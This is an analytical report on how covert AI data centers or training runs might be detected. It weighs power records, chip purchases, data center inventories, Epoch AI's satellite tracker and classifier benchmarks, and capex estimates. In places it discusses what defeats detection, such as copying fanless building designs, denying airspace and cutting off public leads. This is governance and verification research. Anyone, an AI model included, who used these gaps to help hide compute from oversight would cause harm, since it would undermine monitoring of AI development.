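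The United States had about 49,000 commercial buildings above 200,000 square feet, and about 21,000 of them had cooling towers. Only 3 percent of the remaining 5.87 million commercial buildings had cooling towers, but that is about 176,000 buildings, roughly eight times as many.

A 10 MW site differs from ordinary sites mainly in its amount of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten note that its towers stand in tall rows on the ground, unlike the smaller units on the roofs of some commercial buildings. EIA's survey recorded whether a building had a tower but not how large it was, so the 3% is an upper limit on the share of small buildings that resemble a 10 MW site, and the true share is probably far lower. The survey also leaves out factories, many of which have cooling towers.

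The argument from building size is weaker for larger sites. At the same density, 100 MW of computers would need about 215,000 square feet, and buildings of that size commonly have cooling towers. About 10,000 of the 49,000 largest buildings are warehouses, which can look much like data centers until someone checks for cooling equipment. A 100 MW site would still have far more cooling equipment than an office tower, so an analyst would again have to judge how much there is, not just whether there is any.

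Chillers and air conditioners are even weaker signs of a data center. Central chillers serve about 3% of US commercial buildings, or roughly 180,000, and packaged air conditioners serve 43%, or about 2.5 million. Backup generators are no better as a sign. Archinect, an architecture website, reported from the same survey that about 10% of commercial buildings can generate electricity, though this presumably includes solar panels. All inpatient health care buildings can. A large hospital resembles a 1 MW data center in its steady load, chillers and backup power.

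Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that satellites are "unlikely to differentiate AI vs. non-AI data centers" and may even struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, although cooling may help with the latter. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which could be visible from outside, but other AI chips are air-cooled. The judgment probably holds better for sites of 10 to 100 MW than for the largest ones, because few companies other than AI developers and the hyperscalers that serve them have any use for a data center of several hundred megawatts.

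### Chip purchases

A flag based on chip purchases excludes sites without AI chips, including smelters, hospitals, most mines and most ordinary data centers. Its false alarms come from lawful chip buyers. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in chip imports to a region that far exceeds what its declared facilities need. A distributor or a company stocking up for an unfinished data center could also cause such a surge.

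Koopmanschap and Barten give the best available figures for how many chips lack a clear owner. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100 equivalents to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced.

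A million H100e would fill about 100 sites of 10 MW. Most of them presumably belong to small cloud companies, universities and other lawful owners who have not attracted researchers' attention, so 100 is a very loose upper limit on the number of covert sites. The main weakness of this sign is that it identifies owners rather than places, so even analysts who knew every buyer might not know which building to visit.

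### Combining the signs

Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and images as independent sources, so using both narrows the list of suspects more than using either alone. This is largely right for sites that are not data centers. A smelter uses as much power as a data center but doesn't look like one, while a large warehouse may look like one but uses little power. Hospitals are harder to rule out, though mainly at sizes around 1 MW.

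An analyst who combines power records and images will still flag ordinary data centers, because they show the same outward signs as a covert one. Chip records can rule out those that have no AI chips. If the analyst is looking for a hidden site, a good register can then rule out most of the others, leaving lawful AI data centers that are missing from it. If the analyst is looking for a hidden workload, every AI data center with enough chips stays on the list, no matter how many outward signs the analyst checks.

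## What data center inventories count

Koopmanschap and Barten take their range of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW from *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry. Newer inventories often have more entries, but most group data centers by owner, purpose or country and state no minimum power, so their totals can't simply replace the older range.

Some inventories name particular sites. Others give only an estimated number, which can include sites that nobody has listed.

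### A count by power

Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had about 140 data centers above 100 MW and about 400 between 10 and 100 MW. Their 70% confidence intervals were 110 to 225 for the larger sites and 225 to 1,100 for the smaller ones.

The estimate for larger sites starts with what four American companies reported: 17 data centers for Meta, 24 for Google, 29 for Amazon and 14 for Microsoft. It assumes that at least 80% of these 84 sites had more than 100 MW, which gives 67, and that China had half as many, which brings the total to about 100. It then adds about 40 for companies such as Apple and Oracle and for large colocation sites, which rent out space for other companies' hardware, based on only scattered reports.

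Much of this rests on judgment. For example, the Amazon figure comes from a compliance certificate that sorts the company's sites into classes, and Pilz and Heim guessed that the class labeled "Data center location" held the largest ones. Their most specific evidence on size is Meta's statement that it had added 6,400 MW of power to the grid. If that was renewable power producing a third of its maximum on average, it would supply about 125 MW to each of Meta's 17 sites. Pilz and Heim treat this as a lower bound because Meta probably also buys power from older plants.

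They checked the total against the world's electricity use. Data centers drew about 45,000 MW on average. Pilz and Heim assumed that sites above 100 MW accounted for at most half of that, had an average capacity of 200 MW and ran at half load. The largest possible number of such sites is then

0.5 × 45,000 / (200 × 0.5) = 225,

which is also the top of their interval. As they mention in a footnote, though, the 45,000 MW includes about 15,000 MW for cryptocurrency mining. Without the mines the limit falls to 150, barely above their estimate of 140, and if the average site had 150 MW instead of 200 MW it would go back up to 200. So the check makes a total in the thousands implausible, but it can't tell 140 from 200.

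The limit has since risen. IDCA's *Global Data Center Report (2026)* (2026), from an industry body, puts the world's data centers at 67,700 MW, which would allow about 340 sites above 100 MW under the original assumptions. Those assumptions are probably out of date, since new sites are larger and large sites presumably account for more of the total.

The estimate for sites of 10 to 100 MW has much weaker support. Pilz and Heim inferred it from the number of larger sites, and an industry expert told them it was probably the right order of magnitude. They calculated their interval for all sites above 10 MW by adding the lower ends and the upper ends of the intervals for the two size groups. The upper end of that interval is 1,325 sites, of which 1,100 are in the 10 to 100 MW group.

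Their figures also refer to a site's total power, including cooling. At Epoch AI's ratios of total to IT power, 1.2 to 1.4, a site with 100 MW in total has 71 to 83 MW of IT power. By their own reasoning, somewhat fewer than 140 sites had more than 100 MW of IT power in 2023.

### Directories

Pilz and Heim's widest estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, draws on directories and market research. In 2023 Statista gave a total of just under 5,000, without naming its sources. Datacenters.com listed about 2,200 colocation sites, and the research firm 451 Research counted more than 8,500 data centers in the colocation and wholesale segment. Pilz and Heim assumed that colocation made up 40% of all data centers, so they scaled the Datacenters.com figure up to 5,500 and the 451 Research figure up to 21,250.

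They expected all these totals to miss many sites, especially in China and among the smaller data centers that companies run for themselves. The scaling may add to the undercount. Elsewhere they describe 30% to 50% as colocation's share of the world's hardware, and they note that most company-run data centers are about a tenth the size of a colocation site. If so, colocation accounts for well under 40% of sites, and the true total is higher. Nearly all the extra sites would be small, however, so they would hardly affect a count that starts at 10 MW.

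The Federation of American Scientists points out that no single public database covers all data centers. Data Center Map, Baxtel and the Open Source Data Center Atlas from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory collect locations from permits, news articles and other open sources, with varying completeness and accuracy. Some companies, such as Google, publish lists of their own sites. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centers with satellite images, but it sells the results to companies.

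A directory can list thousands of data centers and still contain little information about the largest. Pilz and Heim estimate that only about 0.5% to 1.4% of data centers above 0.1 MW exceed 100 MW, so a directory could miss all of these and still be about 99% complete. Such gaps are likely because, while colocation companies need tenants and presumably want to be listed, Pilz and Heim found little information about data centers that companies build for their own use, which include most of the largest.

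Existing listings are hard to sort by power because companies often publish floor area instead. It may be unclear whether the figure covers the whole campus, one building or only the computer rooms. Even a reliable floor area isn't enough to determine power, because operators pack their hardware at very different densities.

### Hyperscalers' sites

Hyperscalers ran 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. The firm updates its market research every quarter, but its August 2026 release, *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking*, ranks locations and gives no new total. Synergy's *Hyperscale Market Tracker* offers clients definitions, site lists by operator and city, and the average IT load per site.

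The public releases don't define "large" in megawatts. In Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025), chief analyst John Dinsdale explains that the firm leaves out small "points of presence" that some people call cloud data centers, and discounts marketing claims about unbuilt sites. The remaining sites are a mix of owned and leased, and of "large versus super-large". A hall that Microsoft leases in someone else's building can therefore add as much to the total as a campus it built for itself. Hyperscalers own the buildings that hold almost 60% of their capacity and lease the rest.

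A rough calculation suggests that most of these sites are below 100 MW. *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), by Cleanview, which tracks American data center projects, puts operating capacity in the United States at 65 GW. According to IDCA, American data centers draw 29.2 GW, or 45% of that capacity. If data centers in the rest of the world draw the same share of their capacity, global capacity is about 150 GW. Synergy Research Group attributes 48% of the world's capacity to hyperscalers, which makes about 72 GW, or an average of 53 MW for each of the 1,360 sites. Even if the smaller sites had no capacity, only about 720 could reach 100 MW, so the real number must be much lower. The calculation combines three sources that may define a data center differently, and it measures total power, so it supports little more than this upper limit.

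Synergy's figures are hard to reconcile with Pilz and Heim's central estimate. Hyperscalers opened 137 data centers in 2024 and had 1,136 at the end of the year, so unless they closed some, they had about 1,000 at the end of 2023. That is almost twice as many as Pilz and Heim estimated above 10 MW for all operators. Synergy may include many sites below 10 MW, or count buildings separately where Pilz and Heim counted a campus. If neither is true, Pilz and Heim's central estimate was too low, though 1,000 is within their interval.

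The hyperscale count leaves out about half of the world's data center capacity. Other colocation facilities hold 20%, and data centers that companies and other organizations run on their own premises hold 32%. A government with a secret program might well choose one of these. The count also misses most neoclouds, which are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) puts the number of neocloud sites at 696 in 2026. Adding them to Synergy's total could count some sites twice, because CoreWeave, a large neocloud, is already among the 21 companies that Synergy follows. Synergy followed 19 companies in early 2025, so part of the rise in its count from 1,136 to 1,360 may come from the longer list.

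### China

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project, lists 207 AI data centers that belong to Chinese organizations. Of these, 106 were operating and 101 were only announced. Announced sites can't host a training run yet, so only about half of the 207 are possible candidates. Two of the sites are abroad, an operating one in Jakarta and an announced one in Pasig in the Philippines. An inventory of sites on Chinese territory would omit both.

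To get onto the list, a site had to meet four conditions:

- Chinese sources call it an "intelligence computing center" (智算中心) or a "supercomputing center" (超算中心).
- Authoritative Chinese sources describe it as serving deep learning, machine learning or "advanced algorithm-driven services".
- A Chinese organization owns it.
- Someone announced it publicly before March 2025.

None of the conditions for inclusion concerns size. A small municipal center with the right name qualifies, while a cloud company's large campus may not, even if it contains thousands of AI chips. Strider and SCSP found capacity figures for 184 sites, which total more than 750 exaFLOPS (750 × 10^18 operations per second), or about 4 exaFLOPS per site. If the figures refer to 8-bit or 16-bit operations, the average site has about 2,000 to 4,000 H100e and would need 3 to 6 MW of IT power using H100s, which is below the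 lowest cut-off of 10 MW.

The same figures limit how many sites on the list could exceed 100 MW. If all 750 exaFLOPS came from H100s at sites that large, the chips would fill about five to eleven sites, or twice as many if they needed twice the power for the same work. Pilz and Heim's assumption for 2023 implies about 33 Chinese sites above 100 MW. The two figures are compatible because Pilz and Heim included ordinary cloud data centers, while Strider and SCSP did not.

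Pilz and Heim assume that China has half as many data centers as the United States, which may still be too many. In early 2025 Synergy put 54% of the world's hyperscale capacity in the United States and about 15% in China. IDCA's figures for data center electricity use, 29.2 GW for the United States and 8.5 GW for China, give nearly the same ratio. If Chinese data centers are about as large as American ones, China would have little more than a quarter as many. Using that ratio would lower Pilz and Heim's total of 140 sites by about 15, which is well within their interval.

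Chinese sources give a higher number of AI data centers. An analyst at a consultancy affiliated with China's industry ministry said that China had begun or completed more than 250 by mid-2024. Strider and SCSP quote this in the body of their study, but their executive summary describes the 250 as built or announced. Official targets and statistics measure computing power instead of sites. The government aimed for 300 exaFLOPS by 2025, 35% of it for AI, and a research institute under the ministry reported a total of 246 exaFLOPS in June 2024. These figures help estimate China's total computing power, but not the number of sites a searcher would have to check.

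Public lists of data centers are least complete in China. Pilz and Heim relied on public data about the United States and Europe and warned that their findings might not fully apply to the Chinese market. The atlas from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory covers only the United States. Strider and SCSP depended on public announcements, and dozens of the organizations behind the sites they found have ties to the Chinese military, which has little reason to announce its own data centers. Treating every unlisted data center as suspicious would therefore cause more false alarms in China than in the United States.

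### One campus, several entries

The main counts measure different things:

| Source | Count | What it covers | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Heim | 140 (110–225) | Sites above 100 MW of total power | Company reports, an assumption for China, a check against electricity use | 2023 |
| Pilz and Heim | 400 (225–1,100) | Sites of 10 to 100 MW | Inference from the number of larger sites | 2023 |
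| Pilz and Heim | 10,000–30,000 | Sites above 0.1 MW | Directory totals, scaled up | 2023 |
| Synergy Research Group | 1,360 | Hyperscalers' "large" data centers, owned or leased | Tracking of each company | End of 2025 |
| ABI Research | 696 | Neoclouds' data centers | Market research | 2026 |
| Strider and SCSP | 106 operating, 101 announced | Chinese-owned AI data centers of any size | Search of open sources | March 2025 |

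Much of the difference between inventories may come from what they treat as one data center. Epoch AI counts the Abilene campus, which has 824 MW of IT power, as a single site. Each building has about 105 MW, so an inventory of buildings would list about eight entries for the campus. An inventory sorted by operator might list two, because Oracle runs the existing site for OpenAI and work began in October 2026 on another 450 MW at Abilene for Microsoft, according to Cleanview.

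Counting campuses instead of buildings can raise the number of sites above a high power cut-off and lower the number above a low one. Ten 15 MW buildings on one campus are one site above both 10 MW and 100 MW if the analyst counts campuses, but ten sites above 10 MW and none above 100 MW if the analyst counts buildings. The choice matters less at the 100 MW cut-off for the newest American buildings, many of which will exceed 100 MW of total power on their own. Developers began 65 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined 8.4 GW, or an average of about 129 MW.

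A false-positive rate has to use the same unit as the count. If a method examines images of single buildings and wrongly flags 1% of them, a campus with ten buildings would have an almost 10% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors were independent. Neighboring buildings usually look alike, so the true chance is probably lower, but multiplying 1% by the number of campuses would still underestimate the number of false flags.

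Journalists sometimes confuse markets with individual data centers. Synergy's August 2026 ranking covers the 20 largest markets for hyperscale data centers, 15 of which are American. A market is a state or metropolitan area that may hold many data centers. TechRadar's *America now dominates the world's biggest AI data centers* described these markets as "15 of the world's 20 biggest AI data centers". Anyone who took this literally would miscount the data centers by a large factor and assume that every site in the ranking is for AI.

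To find a hidden site, an analyst needs names and addresses, so a list like Strider and SCSP's is more useful than a better estimate of the total. To find a hidden workload, the analyst has to check every site with enough power and AI chips, and none of these inventories counts those sites. Pilz and Heim sorted sites by power but did not identify which had AI chips, while Strider and SCSP selected for AI but not for size. Synergy's public total does not sort sites by power or select for AI. To identify sites with both enough power and AI chips, an analyst has to examine large sites one at a time.

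## What satellite-based trackers find and what they miss

Epoch AI examines large sites one at a time, and its tracker is the closest thing to a public list of data centers with enough power and AI chips for a large training run. How useful it is for finding covert training depends on how accurate its estimates are and how sites get added to it.

### From a lead to an estimate

Epoch AI's researchers start with mentions of data centers in company announcements, news, social media and other databases. For example, they learned from The New York Times about Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon data center already identified in Indiana. They sometimes find other sites by chance, as when they found Amazon and Microsoft sites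 while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

Trackers then check that a building is an AI data center by looking for three things around it. Cooling units, usually boxes with fans on top, stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along its sides. A nearby substation connects it to the grid, though in China the substation is often inside its own building. A factory may have any one of these, but Epoch AI considers the combination distinctive. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

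The next step is to estimate power, which owners often don't publish, from the heat that the cooling equipment can remove. The formula is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The researchers estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, using relationships they found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They divide that capacity by the overhead because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Counting fans requires images of about 30 cm per pixel or better.

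The model can estimate cooling capacity accurately, as it did for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model calculates a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

When the researchers know the number and type of chips at a site, they calculate its power from those instead. They trust this method more but can rarely use it. Permits are another check, because a company that installs diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit listing their number and size. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers.

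The last step is usually to estimate a site's chips from its power. If nobody has disclosed the hardware, the researchers assume that the site holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. They would therefore assume that a Microsoft data center that opened by mid-2025 contains Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. This risks some circular reasoning, because Epoch AI bases its figures for xAI's chip purchases, and partly those for Amazon's, on its own analysis of the companies' data centers. The researchers say they use only the independent parts of the purchase data for this step.

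### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and its model's estimates for both were nearly perfect. At other sites, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because the researchers adjusted the model after finding larger errors against the same reference data. The specifications of cooling products alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction.

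A separate analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 100 MW would then have an 80% chance of having between 71 and 140 MW. The estimates for about 20 of the sites in the tracker would be off by more than that factor. The error matters most for sites near one of the cut-offs. New Carlisle, listed at 1,037 MW, could easily be below 1,000 MW.

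Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause larger errors. When the researchers applied their cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat than cooling towers with fans of the same size. The researchers noticed the error because the estimate was so implausible, but they might well have missed one that made a site look 50% larger.

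Amazon's standard building is a harder case because it has no obvious fans outside and the model doesn't work on it. It can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. Amazon presumably didn't choose the design to hide anything, but a government that wanted to hide a data center could copy it.

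Chip estimates are less stable than power estimates. On November 1, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the tracker, raised a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 157 to 199 MW and from 76,000 to 97,000 H100e. Five days later, Epoch changed its view of which chips the site held and cut the figure to 53,000 H100e, while the power estimate fell by only 2 MW. On the earlier assumptions, a run of Grok 4's size needs 93,000 H100e for 90 days. The estimated time for such a run at the site therefore rose from three months to more than five, although the building had not changed. A count of candidate sites based on power would have been unaffected.

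The log separates revisions from new construction, which can be hard to tell apart in the headline figures. The estimate for Abilene rose from 421 MW in late October to 824 MW on November 1. About half of that increase was a revision of the existing estimate, and the rest was new capacity.

### Where the estimate for the largest site comes from

Colossus 2 is now the largest site in the tracker. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), updated on August 12, put its IT power at 946 MW as of mid-June. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, gives the same figure, which Epoch AI still used on November 27. By November 30 Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. The new power figure is about halfway between 946 MW and the 1,531 MW that the August page projected for February 2027, so the increase probably reflects new equipment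 rather than a correction. Two sites now exceed the highest cut-off of 1,000 MW, up from one a few days earlier.

The 946 MW seems to come from a company document more than from satellite images. SpaceX's S-1 filing, the document a company submits before it first sells shares to the public, gives the power of each group of servers at Colossus 2. Multiplying those figures by 1.14, Epoch AI's allowance for other IT equipment, reproduces its estimates exactly:

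| Date of estimate | Server power added, from the filing | Multiplied by 1.14 | Running total | Epoch AI's IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 239 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 220 MW | 251 MW | 490 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | at least 400 MW | 456 MW | 946 MW | 946 MW |

The images served as a check on the filing. In June, the estimate of IT power was about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the gas turbines, or 90% and 95% of the figure based on the filing. This close agreement makes both the method and the filing more believable. But a covert site files nothing with a stock market regulator, so an analyst would have only the images, which have a wider margin of error.

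Epoch AI's power estimate for Abilene also relies partly on public information. It compared six sources, some of them direct reports of the site's capacity. They gave figures from 139 to 190 MW for the total power of each building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The quality of the tracker's best estimates depends on how much owners and local authorities have made public.

### Images against announcements

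Satellite images are most useful for checking claims about a known site. Elon Musk announced on January 19, 2026, that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a satellite image published by Epoch AI suggested that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling.

The Federation of American Scientists tested the approach on two sites, comparing images with what companies had said. The report's author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI's tracker, so the report is not an independent check on Epoch AI's method.

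One site is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna Data Centers, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before confirms this, showing a marked perimeter and disturbed earth. On April 21, 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in an image from late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Its first schedule, which had the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, was also wrong. By April 2025 the company was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase, which the images make more plausible.

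The other site is the original Colossus in Memphis. Its owner, then called xAI, had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 permanent turbines it was by then allowed. The Federation counts this as a success for monitoring from above and argues that a satellite could also have found the turbines. That may be right, but the photographs that exposed the violation were taken from an airplane, on a flight commissioned for the purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can deny its airspace to such flights, and a state with a large covert site would have good reason to do so.

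Colossus also shows how much a power estimate can depend on disclosures. The local utility had stated that one of the site's substations would supply 150 MW, which gave the Federation a known capacity to compare with. It saw that another substation was about the same size and inferred that it would also supply 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. Epoch AI's calculations for the whole site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* listed the site's IT power as 340 MW.

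Forecasts of when a site will open are less reliable than estimates of what is already built. When Epoch AI launched the tracker in November 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026, Meta's Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Going by its later estimates and its usual ratios of total to IT power, Colossus 2 reached that level between April and June and Abilene around the start of November. Prometheus had not reached it by the end of November. Epoch's forecast of 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2's computing capacity in 2026 was roughly accurate.

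In both of the Federation's cases, the analyst knew where to look. The earliest image of the Ajman site, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards with vehicles and some temporary storage units, five months before Khazna announced anything. Someone who came across that image by chance would have had no reason to suspect a data center. A hidden site would look much the same at that stage, and no later announcement would identify it.

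### What the tracker covers

Epoch AI's tracker began with 13 sites, all in the United States. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered, a share Epoch AI put at about 15%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 86 sites and a 44% share for September 16, 2026. The tracker had 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power on November 27 and 99 sites with 15.7 GW three days later. On December 3, Epoch AI estimated that it had located 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

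The number of tracked sites has grown more than sevenfold in a year while coverage has roughly tripled, partly because the researchers started with the largest sites and partly because the world's stock of chips grew in the meantime. Between September and December they added at least 13 sites, and coverage rose by two percentage points. The interval around the coverage estimate is wide, so the computing capacity they have not located could be anything from a fifth to more than two-thirds of the total.

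The 99 sites include some that are still below 100 MW, because Epoch AI generally lists a site if it should reach about 100 MW of IT power when complete, and it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. Anthropic's Lake Mariner, for example, had only 42 MW until the end of October, when it rose to 210 MW. The tracker also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, although an operator could have filled an older building with AI chips since. Dividing the number of sites by the coverage would therefore not give a reliable world total.

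### Why public leads say little about hidden sites

The tracker's 46% coverage is the share of ordinary AI computing that it captures, not its chance of finding a covert site. Most of that computing is held by companies that have reasons to publicize their data centers or a legal duty to disclose them. They want investors and customers, they need permits, and the local grid operator may report their demand for power. A government hiding a data center would try to cut off all of these leads, so the chance of finding its site through public leads could be close to zero even if the tracker covered every lawful site in the world.

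Epoch AI expects the sites it misses to be mostly below 100 MW. Size is a reasonable guide to whether trackers will find a lawful site, since large building projects attract attention in most places. It is a poorer guide in a country where the press can't report on military construction sites and permits are not public. In New Albany, researchers found sites for which they had no separate leads, but only because those sites were near one they were already looking for.

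Absence from the tracker is also only weak evidence that a data center is covert. If more than half of the world's AI computing is at sites the tracker doesn't list, an unlisted AI data center is most likely an ordinary one that Epoch AI hasn't added yet.

The tracker is more useful for ruling out known sites than for finding covert ones. An analyst whose method flags a large building in Texas can look it up, learn that it belongs to a known company, and cross it off a list of possible hidden sites. An official register would serve this purpose under an agreement, and the tracker already does a fair part of this for the largest sites in the United States.

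Like a register, the tracker does little to help find hidden workloads, and the owners it lists are sometimes guesses. In October 2026 the researchers changed the listed owner of the chips at a site in Ulanqab, China, from the data center company VNET to ByteDance, and marked the new entry as speculative.

### Searching without a lead

To find data centers without relying on leads, an analyst has to search a country's whole territory. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial satellite images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Imaging a country of one million square kilometers once would cost at least $15 million, and probably many times that at a resolution that shows cooling fans.

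Free satellite images are not sharp enough to identify a small data center. Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters, so a 10 MW data center of 2,000 square meters would appear as about 20 pixels. That is enough to notice a new building, but not to see what kind it is. Governments with their own satellites don't have to pay for images by the square kilometer, but they still need people or software to look at them all.

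The Federation doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers this way, because the buildings may look too generic to recognize unless analysts already know where they are. It says construction is the easiest phase to observe. Before a data hall has a roof, an analyst may be able to tell from its foundations how many rows of computers it will hold. Once the hall is finished, little that is visible from above changes except the number of cars. Thermal images might help with finished buildings. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite with a thermal resolution of 3.5 meters, which the Federation expects to be enough to show useful signs from buildings and equipment.

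Koopmanschap and Barten base their claim that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for identifying satellite images that show data centers. In Clymer's sample, it found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW), including a small university cluster.

The largest site that the program missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample contained no sites between that and 10 MW, so the point at which detection fails could be anywhere in that range. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to a site of 4 to 7 MW, which falls within the range. A larger sample could settle whether satellites can help enforce such a limit.

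Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of the test also omits the number of large sites in the sample, and a perfect score on a handful would be much weaker evidence than one on several hundred. The summary doesn't give a false-positive rate either. If the method wrongly flagged 1% of buildings, searching the 49,000 largest commercial buildings in the United States would produce about 490 false flags. Because 10 MW of computers fit into a much smaller building, a thorough search would also have to include the other 5.87 million, which would add almost 59,000 false flags.

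A newer test suggests that false flags and misses are both common. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) compares seven general-purpose models for satellite data on ten classes of infrastructure. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are right. A perfect model scores 1. On data centers, the seven models scored between 0.33 and 0.51, while a baseline with random features scored 0.29. A model that scored 0.51 with equal numbers of misses and false flags would miss about half of the data centers, and about half of its flags would be wrong.

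No model had an F1 score above 0.20 on transmission substations. This is discouraging for automating Epoch AI's method, which uses substations as one of its three signs, although the grid's substations may not look like those beside a data center. The benchmark also kept the models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their output, so a purpose-built program would probably do better. Clymer's program may be an example, but its perfect score on large sites counts only misses, whereas F1 also falls with false alarms.

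As far as the published results show, none of these tests involved a site that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, roughly 10 to 100 MW, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They add that what concealment could achieve is very uncertain.

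## Estimates from capital spending and chip stocks, and a combined count

Analysts can also estimate how many AI data centers exist without locating them. Large companies publish what they spend on buildings and equipment, and researchers estimate how many AI chips the chipmakers have sold. Analysts can divide the spending by the cost per gigawatt to estimate the capacity it could buy, then divide that capacity by the size of a typical site to estimate the number of sites. The chip figures provide a second estimate of capacity. These estimates help to test Epoch AI's estimate that it has located 46% of the world's AI computing.

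### What the spending could buy

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 capex plans of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The total rose from over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. In October Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, which left a total of $720–740 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays figures from the Financial Times, also gives a total of up to $740 billion.

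Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per GW of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility connections. The last column of the table divides each company's planned spending by $38 billion.

| Company | Planned capex for 2026 | IT power it could buy at most |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 5.8 GW |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 5.1–5.4 GW |
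| Microsoft | $170 billion | 4.5 GW |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 3.6–3.8 GW |
| Total | $720–740 billion | 18.9–19.5 GW |

Epoch AI also gives a cost of about $30 billion per GW of total facility power. Dividing by that figure gives 24 GW, but this includes cooling and other overhead, so it can't be compared with the size cut-offs.

Alphabet's accounts support the way Epoch AI divides the cost. The company told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. Epoch AI's split is 68% to 32%.

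The 99 sites in Epoch AI's tracker average about 159 MW of IT power, so 19 GW would fill about 120 sites of that size. The same capacity would fill 190 sites of 100 MW, or 19 of 1,000 MW.

### Why the real number is lower

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%. (Fitzgerald puts the share at over 73%, which doesn't match these figures.) Much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and delivery. If AWS's share is the same for the whole year, excluding Amazon's other spending lowers the four companies' total to about $650 billion, or 17 GW. AWS also buys ordinary servers and storage. Amazon's chief executive says customers use more of these services as they invest in AI, so some of the spending that AI causes also goes to other equipment.

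Companies also pay for sites before they open. Epoch AI's $38 billion is the capital that a site needs by the time it starts operating, whenever the owner spends it. Some of the buildings that opened in 2026 were therefore paid for in 2025, when the four companies spent much less. At the third-quarter 2025 rate of $113 billion a quarter, a full year's spending would buy only about 12 GW. Commitments to future purchases are an even less reliable guide to what exists. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of them at the end of September 2026, more than all four companies' capex for the year.

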